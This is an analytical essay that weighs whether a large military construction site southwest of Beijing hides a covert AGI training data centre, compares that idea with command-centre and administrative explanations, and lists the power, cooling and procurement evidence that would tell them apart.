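One suspicion of this kind concerns a construction site about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. The Financial Times reported on it on 30 January 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. The site covers about 1,500 acres, and main construction began in mid-2024 (Babel's *China is building a military command center in Beijing*). American officials believe it will be a wartime command centre with bunkers for military leaders.

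Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, proposes in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also hide a data center for training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. He points to the complex's size, its heavy security, signs of underground construction and a nearby lake that could supply cooling water. He adds that training works best on one large campus because delays between distant sites slow it down.

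Nearly all of this evidence is just as likely if the site is only a command centre. *Beijing Military City*, a forum thread that reproduces parts of the newspaper's report, quotes a former American intelligence official who expected the site to replace an older complex in the Western Hills and to protect leaders better against bunker-busting bombs. That explains the guards, the concrete and the tunnels. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) reports that the imagery analyst Renny Babiarz saw several possible underground facilities linked by possible passageways, a layout that also fits a bunker.

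The campus that Meta plans in Louisiana covers about 2,250 acres of land, more than the 1,500 acres of the Beijing site. Webster compares the two sites but puts the Meta campus at about 92 acres, which equals the 4 million square feet of buildings that Meta announced. This weakens the comparison. The Beijing site is large enough for a major data center, but so are many other pieces of land in China.

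Its location is a reason for doubt. Since 2022 China has had a national program to move computing to its western regions, where renewable power is plentiful and the air is cooler, according to ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). A government might accept a worse location for better security, but there should be some evidence that it did.

Even the Beijing site may not be a command centre. UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* reports that some experts doubt the ground is suitable for bunkers. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, thought the site was so large that it must be an administrative complex or a training centre.

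Webster acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist check found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the military complex. He adds that a government with a covert program would try to conceal it. That could explain why he found nothing but, as with the empty searches in Iraq, finding nothing is still not evidence that a program exists. If an analyst starts with a 2% chance that a military complex of this size contains a major AI data center, and Webster's check had a 40% chance of finding one, the estimate should fall to about 1.2%.

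Better evidence would have to differ between the explanations.

| Evidence | Major AI data center | Command centre | Training or administrative complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Hundreds of megawatts | Probably tens of megawatts | Probably tens of megawatts |
| Cooling equipment | A great deal, in constant use | Enough for offices, bunkers and some computers | Enough for offices and housing |
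| Deep, reinforced tunnels | No particular need | Expected | Unlikely |
| Purchases | AI chips, servers and large transformers | Secure communications and blast doors | Furniture and classroom equipment |
| New staff | Many data center engineers | Staff officers and communications units | Instructors or administrators |

Public records may contain some of this evidence. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on the Chinese military's procurement documents. An order for thousands of AI chips for this site would be strong evidence of an AI project. An order for a few servers would mean little, since any modern command centre needs computers.

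The best first step is probably to estimate how much power the complex can draw. Looking for visible power lines instead misled the photo interpreters at Tarmiya. A supply of several hundred megawatts would be hard to explain with offices and bunkers, and would justify a much closer look.
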